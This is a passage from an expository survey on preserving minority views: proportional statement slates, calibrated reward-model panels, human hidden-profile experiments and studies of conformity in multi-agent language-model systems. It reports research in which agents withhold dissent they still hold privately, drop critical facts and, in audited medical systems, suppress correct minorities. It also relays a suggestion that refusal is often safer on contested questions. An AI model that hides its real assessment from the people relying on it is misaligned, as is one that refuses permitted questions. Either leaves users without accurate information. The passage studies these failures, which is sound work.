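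If the language model does both tasks perfectly, the result always satisfies the condition. Suppose 25 people would all rate some statement at least $\theta$. All 25 are still available at the start of the first round in which the process sets one of them aside, so the process could choose their statement in that round. Everyone it sets aside in that round, including that member, must therefore rate the statement it does choose at least $\theta$.

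On the car-free streets question, the process might use two rounds for broad expansion and one for expansion with exemptions. The last statement then has to serve the remaining 25 people, 10 who support broad expansion and 15 who want no change, so the process looks for the statement that leaves the least satisfied of them as satisfied as possible. This could be a compromise that is nobody's first choice, such as a one-year trial on a single street. At this point the process works much like a synthesiser that merges drafts, and the slate may satisfy the guarantee without stating the opponents' case.

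Requiring equal numbers of people to be assigned to each statement also keeps a slate from exaggerating support for a minority view. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Without the requirement, a slate with one statement for each side would be acceptable, and a reader might think that opinion was evenly divided. With it, the number of statements expressing a view roughly reflects its support. The drawback is that a balanced slate can contain redundant opinions, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes.

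Boehmer and colleagues also soften the cut-off for small groups by limiting the slate's total words instead of its number of statements. Each group can claim words in proportion to its size. With 160 words for 100 people, the 15 opponents of expansion could claim a statement of up to 24 words, enough to say that they want to keep current access and briefly explain why.

All of this relies on a language model to predict people's opinions of statements they have never seen. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 US residents who had written at length about abortion policy and rated example statements on a seven-point scale. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. They then produced a slate of five statements and asked a new sample of 100 residents to rate them. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating, and 84 of the 100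 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

But 78 said the same of a simpler slate, which GPT-4o had written in one step after reading all the original responses. Much of the benefit may come from offering five statements, however they are produced. The proportional slate was further from violating the guarantee. A violation required 20 people who all preferred some other statement strongly enough. When the researchers tested each slate against the statements on the other, the largest such group had 5 people for the proportional slate and 9 for the simpler one.

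*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that language models predict preferences weakly on contested topics, where slates would be most useful. Boehmer and colleagues calculated how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that every predicted rating is within one point of the truth, and that the statements the model writes win at least 80 per cent of the supporters that the best possible statement would. With four places on the slate, a group then needs 32 members instead of 25 to have a claim, and its best-served member may get a statement two points below the one the group could have had. They also proved that no other procedure can avoid the two-point loss with predictions of that quality. GPT-4o doesn't meet the assumption about ratings, because some of its errors were more than one point, although the average was 0.93. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that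 participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the guarantee.

A system that must deliver one statement can still formally protect minorities. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses the proportional veto core, which gives each group power to block statements in proportion to its size. The 15 residents could block a statement if they all preferred more than 85 per cent of the possible alternatives to it. They would still have no statement of their own, but the system could not choose one that they all ranked near the bottom.

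### Agents that split as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build an AI panel whose members disagree in the same proportions as people do. The method uses reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce high-scoring ones. Developers usually train one reward model on the judgements of many annotators, and often keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first response, a single reward model can only rank it higher or lower, and that ranking doesn't record that 30 per cent preferred the second.

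Halpern and colleagues replace it with several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$, whose weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ add up to 1. For a prompt $x$ and a pair of responses, the panel's split is the total weight of the reward models that score the first response higher:

$$\hat{p}(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)]$$

Let $p^*$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The panel is "$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated" if the average squared difference between $\hat{p}$ and $p^*$, over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most $\varepsilon$. Three reward models with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 match a 70 to 30 split exactly if the first two score the majority's response higher and the third scores the other higher. The same models and weights also have to match the annotators on other pairs.

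A perfectly calibrated panel is computationally hard to find, but Halpern and colleagues prove that an approximately calibrated one can be small, because the number of models it needs grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. To build one, they train the first reward model on the annotators' shares instead of the majority's choices. They then train each further model on the remaining error and readjust all the weights after adding it. On four datasets, panels of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve.

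A designer can use the finished panel in several ways. One is to train a separate language model on each reward model, then show the user all of their answers or merge the answers into one. Another is to select the model that best fits the user's stated preference. A third is to sample one model with probability proportional to its weight, which Halpern and colleagues recommend for creative work such as writing stories. For highly contested issues, they say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population.

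Even a perfectly calibrated panel cannot show what share of people favours each view. Suppose half the residents rank the three policies in the order expand, exempt, keep, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of policies then splits 50 to 50. Now suppose half rank them exempt, expand, keep, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair still splits 50 to 50, but exemptions are now the first choice of half the residents, whereas in the first case they were nobody's. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal such differences, and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of responses. For the same reason, the reward models in a panel may not correspond to real groups of people.

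### Who draws the window, and whom it describes

With each of these methods, someone has to decide which views are eligible. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support, so a new hypothesis with evidence but few supporters can qualify, as can a popular belief with no evidence. They also allow further top-down restrictions, for example on safety grounds. But their definition sets no minimum for evidence or support. They suggest applying it by surveying people, grouping similar answers and keeping those above a minimum level of support, which a designer has to choose.

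Survey respondents can choose only from the views they are shown. Wu and Bodhwani argue that datasets should record who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it defensible and where the judges disagreed. They also warn against relying on an AI judge that nobody has checked against human judgments, especially for views the judge seldom encounters. If the same model lists the views and then scores how complete the list is, it could miss the same view both times.

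Halpern and colleagues draw the boundary by popularity, defining a reward model as an outlier if it disagrees with annotators much more often than the best possible one does. They prove that a designer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but their threshold is very lenient. If the panel's calibration error is 0.01 and the best possible reward model disagrees with a random annotator on 20 per cent of comparisons, a reward model has to disagree on more than 70 per cent to count as an outlier under their theorem. Someone who wanted to exclude extreme views would need to set and justify a stricter rule.

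The choice of population can change a report just as much. Suppose 70 per cent of a hospital's patients but only 40 per cent of its doctors favour a new screening test. If patients make up nine tenths of the population, overall support is 67 per cent. If the two groups count equally, it is 55 per cent. The result of equal weighting also depends on how people are grouped. Counting surgeons and physicians separately, with 40 per cent support in each, would lower the figure to 50 per cent without any change in opinion. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) also seeks to represent a range of viewpoints and uses simulated people. The designer of such a system has to choose whom to simulate.

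A model can report the correct total for a population and still be wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one in which 80 per cent favour an option and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two figures still reports the right total of 50 per cent. Reporting each group separately would expose the mistake, but it requires more data. The margin of error is about 3 points for a survey of 1,000 people and roughly 15 points for a subgroup of 40 within it. All four eligible studies of Overton-style answers in Wu and Bodhwani's review used a general population, and none tested whether an answer covered the range of views within a particular country or social group.

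### Popularity and merit

Even accurate shares for the right population may seem irrelevant to a question of values. Racial segregation once had wide public support in parts of the United States, and that support did nothing to justify it. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help, because votes on such a question may be evidence only of what the voters want.

One reply is that shares can inform a decision without settling it. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A councillor who learns that 15 per cent of residents want to keep current access can look into who they are and whether exemptions would meet their needs, and still vote for broad expansion. Sometimes people's preferences also help determine which choice is best. The hospital's test leads to about 12 needless biopsies for each cancer it finds, and whether patients would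 accept that trade is relevant because they undergo the biopsies. Their opinion of how many cancers the test detects is not relevant in the same way.

The reply works best for a stated distribution, which leaves the reader free to disagree with the majority. It works less well for sampling, where popularity determines which view each user reads, and for slates, where it determines which views appear at all. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defends this use of popularity on the grounds that a position deserves a place because enough people hold it, not because it is a plausible argument in the abstract. The designer, whose judgement may well be biased, then doesn't have to decide which political arguments are good. But an excellent argument that only 2 people in 100 accept isn't guaranteed a place on a slate of fewer than 50 statements, and the councillor can't set aside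 its unpopularity and judge it for herself if she never sees it. A minority report can include the argument however few people accept it, and a system could print the shares alongside to show how unusual the view is.

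## Experiments with human groups that contain a dissenter

A minority report can preserve an unpopular argument only if somebody is willing to make it. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how easily a unanimous group can stop people from dissenting. He seated one student among six to eight secret accomplices and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People judging alone almost never got this wrong. But when the accomplices all named the same wrong line, participants gave that answer too about 37 per cent of the time. When one accomplice gave the correct answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often.

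Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, so a single challenger frees other people to disagree even if the challenger is wrong.

Asch's participants could see the right answer, and the ally only made it easier to say. Psychologists needed a different task to test whether dissent helps a group find an answer that none of its members can see.

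### Facts that only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) studied what psychologists now call a hidden profile. The facts that every group member knows favour a wrong option, while most of the facts that favour the right one are each known to only one member. In the paper's example, three people choose between A and B, with seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing.

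| | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X knows | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member Y knows | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Member Z knows | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| The group knows | all seven | all four |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so all three would vote for B. If they pooled everything they knew, they would choose A.

Discussion could correct the mistake, but a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. If each member has probability $m$ of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to $n$ members comes up with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. With $m = 0.4$, that is 78 per cent for a fact known to all three members and 40 per cent for a fact known to one. On average, the group would then hear 3.2 facts for A and 3.1 for B, and A's large advantage would almost disappear. Stasser and Titus argued that people also tend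 to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which here would shift the discussion towards B.

In their experiment, groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and each rival had four. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose the best candidate. In another 21 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes but all of his negative ones, and 24 per cent of these groups chose him.

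Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the missing facts, so in a further set of groups they gave two members information that favoured one of the weaker candidates and two members information that favoured the other. The disagreement didn't help, and only 12 per cent of the 17 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. In all, seven groups with incomplete information chose him, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

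This result may be weak evidence about disagreement, because the students often didn't form the preferences that their information was meant to produce. By a later calculation, preferences matched the intended ones in at most 15 of the 57 groups.

### Groups that disagreed before they met

In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) instead compared groups by the preferences their members actually held. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. Half the groups in which everyone preferred a different candidate found the best one, compared with 5 per cent of those that split two to one and none of those that agreed. But when each member prefers a different candidate, one of them must already prefer the best one, and those groups might have succeeded because of that person and not because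 of the disagreement.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. Their 447 student participants played members of an airline committee choosing a pilot. The best candidate had seven positive attributes and three negative ones, and each of the others had four positive and six negative. But each student received only part of this information, in which the best candidate had three positive and three negative attributes and each of the others had four positive and two negative.

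The students memorised their information and privately named a favourite candidate. The researchers used these choices to form groups of three with different patterns of agreement. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that its decision had to be unanimous. They discarded 14 groups because of problems with the videotapes, which left 135.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
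|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, one prefers another | 28% |
| All three prefer different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, one prefers the best | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, one prefers the best | 59% |
| Every member has all the information | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when no member initially preferred the best candidate. Of the 46 divided groups of this kind, 12 chose him, compared with 2 of the 28 groups that began in agreement. The evidence for this difference is fairly thin, because one more success among those 28 groups would have made it statistically insignificant at the 5 per cent level. The effect of having one member who preferred the best candidate is much clearer, since 26 of the 42 groups with such a member chose him. However, the researchers couldn't assign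 that preference at random. They had to use students who had picked the best candidate from partial information, and those students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Whether a group split two to one or three ways made no difference to its success rate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues still recommend choosing members with three different views where possible, because people voice dissent more readily when they don't face a united majority and a wider range of views is more likely to include the right one.

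A vote before the discussion would have picked the wrong candidate in every group that split two to one. In 12 groups, no member preferred the best candidate at first, but the group still chose that candidate after discussion. No method of choosing among the members' first answers could have done the same. A minority report written before the discussion in these groups would have recommended another wrong candidate, and would have been useful only if it also gave the facts that only its author knew.

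The disagreement seems to have kept people talking. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that began in agreement. Divided groups also repeated facts about twice as often, and their repetitions were less biased towards facts that everyone knew or that supported the speaker's favourite. In one group that began in agreement, the members exchanged no facts and stopped talking once they found that their preferences matched.

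Once Schulz-Hardt and colleagues adjusted for how much each group discussed the best candidate, the initial disagreement had no significant effect of its own. This fits the idea that disagreement works by bringing neglected facts into the discussion, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control what the groups talked about. Longer discussion is probably not enough, since groups in several earlier experiments discussed more without deciding significantly better. It matters which facts come up. Winquist and Larson found in *Information pooling* (1998) that decision quality in a similar task depended only on how much of the discussion concerned facts that members had not shared beforehand.

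A member who was right from the start helped more directly. Groups with such a member mentioned 77 per cent of the facts about the best candidate, compared with 58 per cent in other divided groups, although they didn't talk more overall. That member didn't have enough information to prove the case alone, so the group had to assemble the proof from what all three members knew.

All these experiments use a task designed to make first impressions wrong. In a trial run of the pilot task, 87 per cent of students who saw all the information chose the best candidate, but only 11 per cent of those who saw one member's share did. We therefore can't tell from these results how much dissent helps a group whose majority is usually right. Such a group might spend the extra 11 minutes confirming what it already knew, or might abandon a correct answer.

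### Assigned and sincere dissent

If nobody disagrees, an organiser can ask someone to act as a devil's advocate and argue against the group's preferred plan. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, the challenger also proposes an alternative. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that in past research groups performed better with either technique than with approaches that relied on expert advice without organised conflict. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as evidence that artificial dissent improves decisions, but add that some of the benefit could come from the structure these techniques give the discussion.

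Nemeth has long doubted that assigned dissent works, and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated by computer about how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low amount. Each then saw messages that appeared to come from the other three, but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one message argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was the sender's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the sender to play devil's advocate.

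All participants read the same arguments. Those who thought the dissent was sincere then listed thoughts on both sides of the question. Those who thought they were reading a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their own position, which is the opposite of what the technique is meant to achieve.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if people knew that she believed what she was saying. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. She appeared either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown, opposed to her script or in line with it. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, and the three kinds of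 devil's advocate did equally poorly. Asking the advocate to argue for a position removed the benefit of dissent, even when everyone knew that she agreed with it.

Nemeth's explanation is that people can't change the mind of someone playing a part, so they don't engage with the objections in the same way. This is plausible, but the experiments measured the thoughts and solutions people produced. They didn't measure whether a group chose correctly, and a group can produce more creative solutions without choosing a better one.

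*Uncovering hidden profiles*, by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, did measure decisions. It compared how teams with and without a devil's advocate handled hidden profiles, and according to Roberto (2012), the teams with an advocate performed much better. The researchers had asked the advocates to question assumptions and encourage people to think differently. That is a broader job than defending one position from a script, which might explain why the results look so much more favourable than Nemeth's. But nobody observed the advocates during the discussions, so it is not known what they did.

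These findings are partly compatible, because Waddell and colleagues compared an assigned dissenter with no dissenter, while Nemeth was mainly interested in how an assigned dissenter compares with a sincere one. An assigned dissenter could be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action and found that it fell over a series of decisions in groups that had disagreed beforehand and also used a devil's advocate.

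If people respond differently to an objection when they believe it was assigned, readers of an AI panel's report might do the same. They might give an objection less thought if they know a designer instructed an agent to object than if the agent reached that conclusion without being told to. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved AI.

### Readers who were not in the room

The dissenters in the pilot experiment could answer questions, and their colleagues could respond with facts of their own. The majority also couldn't ignore them, because the decision had to be unanimous. A reader can skip a written minority report, and can't question its author unless the system allows follow-up questions. If the reader knows a fact that would change the dissenter's mind or complete the dissenter's argument, the fact and the argument may never be combined. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues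 warn that reading a dissenting opinion on paper may have different effects from discussing one.

Nemeth's experiments are closer to a written report, because the participants read the dissenter's arguments on a screen. They suggest that written dissent can broaden people's thinking without face-to-face conversation. But the participants thought they were dealing with a colleague in the same discussion, and in the second experiment she kept objecting for eight rounds, whereas a paragraph at the end of a recommendation presents the objection only once.

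Written reports avoid some of the problems of live dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that dissent in real organisations can prolong meetings and cause conflict, and that some people then withdraw from the task or the group.

The reader's own first impression is a further obstacle. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a fact less credible if it contradicted their preference, or if nobody else in the group had known it beforehand. The decisive fact in a minority report may well have both disadvantages. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* describes how people stick to faulty preferences in hidden profiles even without group discussion. In the paper's experiment, participants were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information about each one. A minority report could arrange the facts this way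 for its readers, though they might benefit less than the participants, who did the work themselves.

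## Experiments on whether dissent survives discussion among AI agents

A minority report written after the agents have talked can contain only the dissent that remains. By then, an agent may have dropped a correct objection, or may still give it when asked in private but no longer raise it with the group. Researchers have begun to measure both effects, often with hidden-profile tasks like those psychologists gave to human groups.

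Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a hidden-profile test of its Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. With Mythos 5, the best performer, a majority chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Those other models did worse than a coin toss because the facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option, and discussion usually failed to overcome them. One agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the problems themselves were not too hard.

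Older models did badly too. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, had groups of four GPT-4.1 agents choose where to send villagers in a disaster. Only 1.1 per cent of agents chose correctly before discussion, rising to 20 per cent after 15 rounds. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 43.3 per cent of the time. Groups of people did about as poorly as the groups of agents, with correct choices going from 19.8 to 15.6 per cent, a drop that chance could explain.

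Li and colleagues also varied how cooperative the agents' instructions were. Cooperative agents tended to seek agreement instead of information. Agents told to contradict one another raised a wider range of views and were more accurate individually, but their groups had more difficulty converging. This matters less for a system that delivers a minority report, since it doesn't need every agent to agree.

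Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter doesn't always help, however. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Giving more weight to a lone dissenter will improve an agent's decisions in a hidden-profile task but worsen them when one of the scouts is lying.

### When a correct minority grows

Discussion rescues some groups from a wrong majority and not others. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, explain the difference with a mathematical model. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and both are either right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the latest statements of $q$ others, where $q$ is at least three. If most of them match its belief, the agent states that belief. If most of them contradict it, the agent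 does one of two things:

- With probability $c$, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then also comes to believe that answer with probability $a$, the internalisation rate.
- With probability $1-c$, it states its own belief.

An agent that states its own belief also reconsiders it with probability $\rho$ times the share of visible statements that contradict it. If it reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability $r$.

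Now suppose that almost everyone is wrong. The few agents who are right see only wrong statements. One that withholds is still right afterwards with probability $1-a$. One that speaks reconsiders with probability $\rho$ and then goes wrong with probability $1-r$, so it stays right with probability $1-\rho(1-r)$. The share of right agents who stay right is therefore

$$c(1-a) + (1-c)\,[1-\rho(1-r)]$$

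Those who speak also win converts. On average, $q$ other agents see each right statement. It makes up $1/q$ of what each of them sees, so each reconsiders with probability $\rho/q$ and then becomes right with probability $r$. The $q$s cancel, which leaves $\rho r$ converts per speaker. Since only a share $1-c$ of right agents speak, converts add $(1-c)\rho r$ to the expression above. The total is the factor by which the correct minority grows or shrinks:

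$$\Lambda(c) = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the net correction rate, the rate at which open disagreement moves agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away. The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that $(1-c)\gamma$ must be larger than $ca$. Solving for $c$ gives the critical withholding rate:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

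(In the full model, statements lag one round behind beliefs. This changes the speed of growth but not the threshold.)

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the model with $\rho = 1$, $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, which give $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^*$ of about 0.55. If 100 agents in a very large group are right and the withholding rate is 0.3, then 30 of them withhold, and 15 of those adopt the majority's answer. The other 70 speak. Fourteen of them reconsider and switch to a wrong answer, but the 70 also convert 56 other agents, so the minority grows to 127.

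If the withholding rate is 0.8 instead, 80 agents withhold and 40 of them adopt the wrong answer. The 20 who speak convert only 16 others, and 4 of the 20 adopt the wrong answer themselves. The minority shrinks from 100 to 72 and keeps shrinking until it disappears.

Lowering $a$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the threshold from 0.55 to 0.86. If $a$ were zero, agents would never come to believe what they said to fit in, and withholding alone could not keep the group in a wrong consensus. But if reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, so that $r$ is one half or less, a tiny correct minority can't grow even if everyone speaks openly. The threshold applies only to recovery from a wrong majority, since a group in which everyone is right stays right at any withholding rate as long as $\gamma$ is positive.

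For someone writing a minority report, $c$ and $a$ describe different losses. If an agent withholds its dissent, that dissent is missing from the transcript, but asking the agent privately can still recover it. Once an agent has come to accept the majority's answer, only a record made before then will show that it disagreed.

### Instructions, reasoning and the facts agents share

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models in a hiring task. Five agents read a briefing with three findings favouring the weaker candidate and one favouring the stronger. Each agent also held private findings, and all the findings together favoured the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, an agent made a public recommendation and could disclose one of its findings. It also gave a private answer in response to a separate query that the other agents could not see.

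Some teams were instructed to answer honestly and told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Others were told that the team valued cohesion and that contradicting the group had serious downsides. A third set received neither instruction. Agents withheld dissent least often under the honesty instruction and most often under the cohesion instruction. The further a team's withholding rate rose above its own threshold, the less discussion improved on a vote over the agents' first answers.

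Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld less often than the others. They still exceeded their thresholds under all three instructions, because they often adopted the majority's answer in private as well. Mansuri and colleagues then switched reasoning off in five models and reduced it to the lowest setting in a sixth. Withholding did not change consistently. Internalisation fell in some models and rose in none, while net correction and the gain from discussion increased in all six.

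The reasoning models also mostly disclosed findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion.

To test whether withholding private answers causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues wrote down their predictions and then overrode the public answers of four models. When the software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost vanished. When it replaced each public answer with the agent's private one, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private, so the replacement changed little.

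The measured withholding rate counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the round before. It can therefore include agents that read new evidence and changed their minds, as well as agents that hid their dissent. With the reasoning models, in most of these rounds both the disclosed evidence and the agent's new private answer favoured the majority. Many of those agents were responding sensibly to a misleading selection of facts.

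The same pattern appeared on two outside benchmarks, one of hidden profiles and one of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a third that requires multi-step fact-finding. The model also predicts too few recoveries from a wrong majority. In the logs, these recoveries happened when a hidden fact reached the group, but the model's equations include only answers, not facts. The human groups studied by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues seem to have recovered in the same way.

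How often agents withheld information also varied with what they knew. They withheld it least often when each private fact ruled out an option completely, and most often in the medical task, where most private clues were neutral. An instruction to be honest may therefore do little to get agents to share evidence that is weak on its own but decisive when combined with other evidence.

### What an agent still represents after giving in

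An agent's answer to a private question may also be swayed by the majority. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, instead examined the internals of four open models. They used factual statements that can only be completed by working out an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must work out that the country is Spain. An agent first completed such a statement alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

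As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether its internal activity still represented Spain, a word that appeared nowhere in the conversation. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words the model is close to producing. Their score is how often the lens ranked the intermediate step among its top 100 word fragments, minus how often it ranked an unrelated place or university there. The scores below are for agents that gave in. In one condition, the agent could still see its first answer, and in the other the researchers replaced that answer with a note that the agent had submitted one.

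| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, visible | Score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When agents couldn't see their own first answer, those of all four models still internally represented the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one. They must have worked out the premise again from the question, since they couldn't read it in their earlier text. A unanimous vote can therefore include agents that have computed part of the argument against the answer they voted for.

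Hiding an agent's own first answer from it had a large effect on conformity, but the direction depended on the model. The smaller Qwen model went from almost never giving in to nearly always doing so, while Llama gave in less often. A designer who wants agents to resist conforming can't assume that showing them their earlier answers will help, and would need to test it on the specific model.

The peers' reasoning also affected how often agents gave in. When the peers named the right country but the wrong capital, the rate was 8 per cent instead of 90 for Llama agents and 6 per cent instead of 39 for the larger Qwen. It barely changed for Gemma. Agents may be more likely to reject a wrong answer when the faulty step is visible, though these comparisons were exploratory and the messages also differed in length.

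A model may represent a premise without believing the answer that follows from it. Ni and Zou tried to strengthen the representation directly. This restored the original answer in up to 41 per cent of trials with the smaller Qwen model and 19 per cent with the larger, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated place. It had almost no effect on Gemma or Llama.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The premise nearly disappeared from three of the models when a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer, even though nobody had tried to persuade them. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on the lens's readings of their internal states was no more accurate than a vote on the answers they stated in the first round after seeing one another's answers.

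### Facts and positions that drop out

Some dissent disappears because the agents stop mentioning the facts behind it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this on 1,044 questions from news stories and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed. They broke each story into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. They then gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and let them talk for three rounds.

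When GPT-4.1 agents could all read one another's messages, the group's messages together still contained 66 per cent of the critical facts in the news stories after one round, 44 per cent after two and 32 per cent after three. Across three models and three communication patterns, groups lost between 21.7 and 72.4 per cent of these facts. When the GPT-4.1 agents wrote three rounds of messages without seeing anyone else's, they lost only 19.2 per cent, so most of the loss came from interaction.

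Some compression is useful, but an aggregator that reads only the final messages will miss any facts that appear only earlier in the transcript. The facts that survived were also more general than those that dropped out. Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether someone who had only the surviving facts would get a misleading picture of the issue. The answer was yes for 64.5 per cent of the moral dilemmas and 58.4 per cent of the news stories.

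The agents' positions converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when a group splits evenly. In a group of five, a 3 to 2 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a 4 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.50. Entropy fell steadily from round to round.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions distinct but did little to preserve the facts. A minority report from such a group might state the dissenters' conclusion but omit the evidence for it. Groups that mixed models from different companies did somewhat better, keeping 60 per cent of the critical facts in the news stories after three rounds, compared with 36 per cent for groups of different GPT models.

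### An audit of medical systems

Medical multi-agent systems imitate a consultation by giving agents roles such as radiologist or surgeon and combining their opinions. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an AI auditor to check six such systems for ten kinds of failure across 14,400 cases. The researchers had identified these kinds of failure by reading earlier logs.

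| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating facts or image findings that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| | Ignoring the required input, such as a scan | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Assigning roles that don't fit the case | 22.7% |
| | Giving generic comments instead of specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
| | Repeating initial views | 98.4% |
| | Leaving conflicts unresolved | 9.3% |
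| Final decision | Suppressing a correct minority | 5.1% |
| | Following an agent because of its role | 28.8% |
| | Overlooking contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.5% |
| | Reversing an answer between rounds on the same evidence | 18.5% |

The systems suppressed a correct minority in about one in 20 of all cases. Not every case had a correct minority, so the share of correct minorities that were suppressed must be higher.

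The rate was just under 4 per cent when systems reached a decision in the first round and 17 to 19 per cent when they did so in the second or third. The difference may not mean that longer discussion is worse for minorities, because the cases still under discussion after the first round were probably harder. The auditor also made fewer than 1,000 such checks in the later rounds, compared with more than 14,000 in the first.

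In one case, the agent acting as radiologist identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other agents read them as normal, and the final answer matched theirs. A one-sentence minority report would have shown the doctor which part of the scan to check.

The system should check the scan itself rather than always follow the radiologist or the majority. In another case, about a CT scan of the pelvis, it sided with the agent labelled as a radiologist against two others because of the label, without checking the image.

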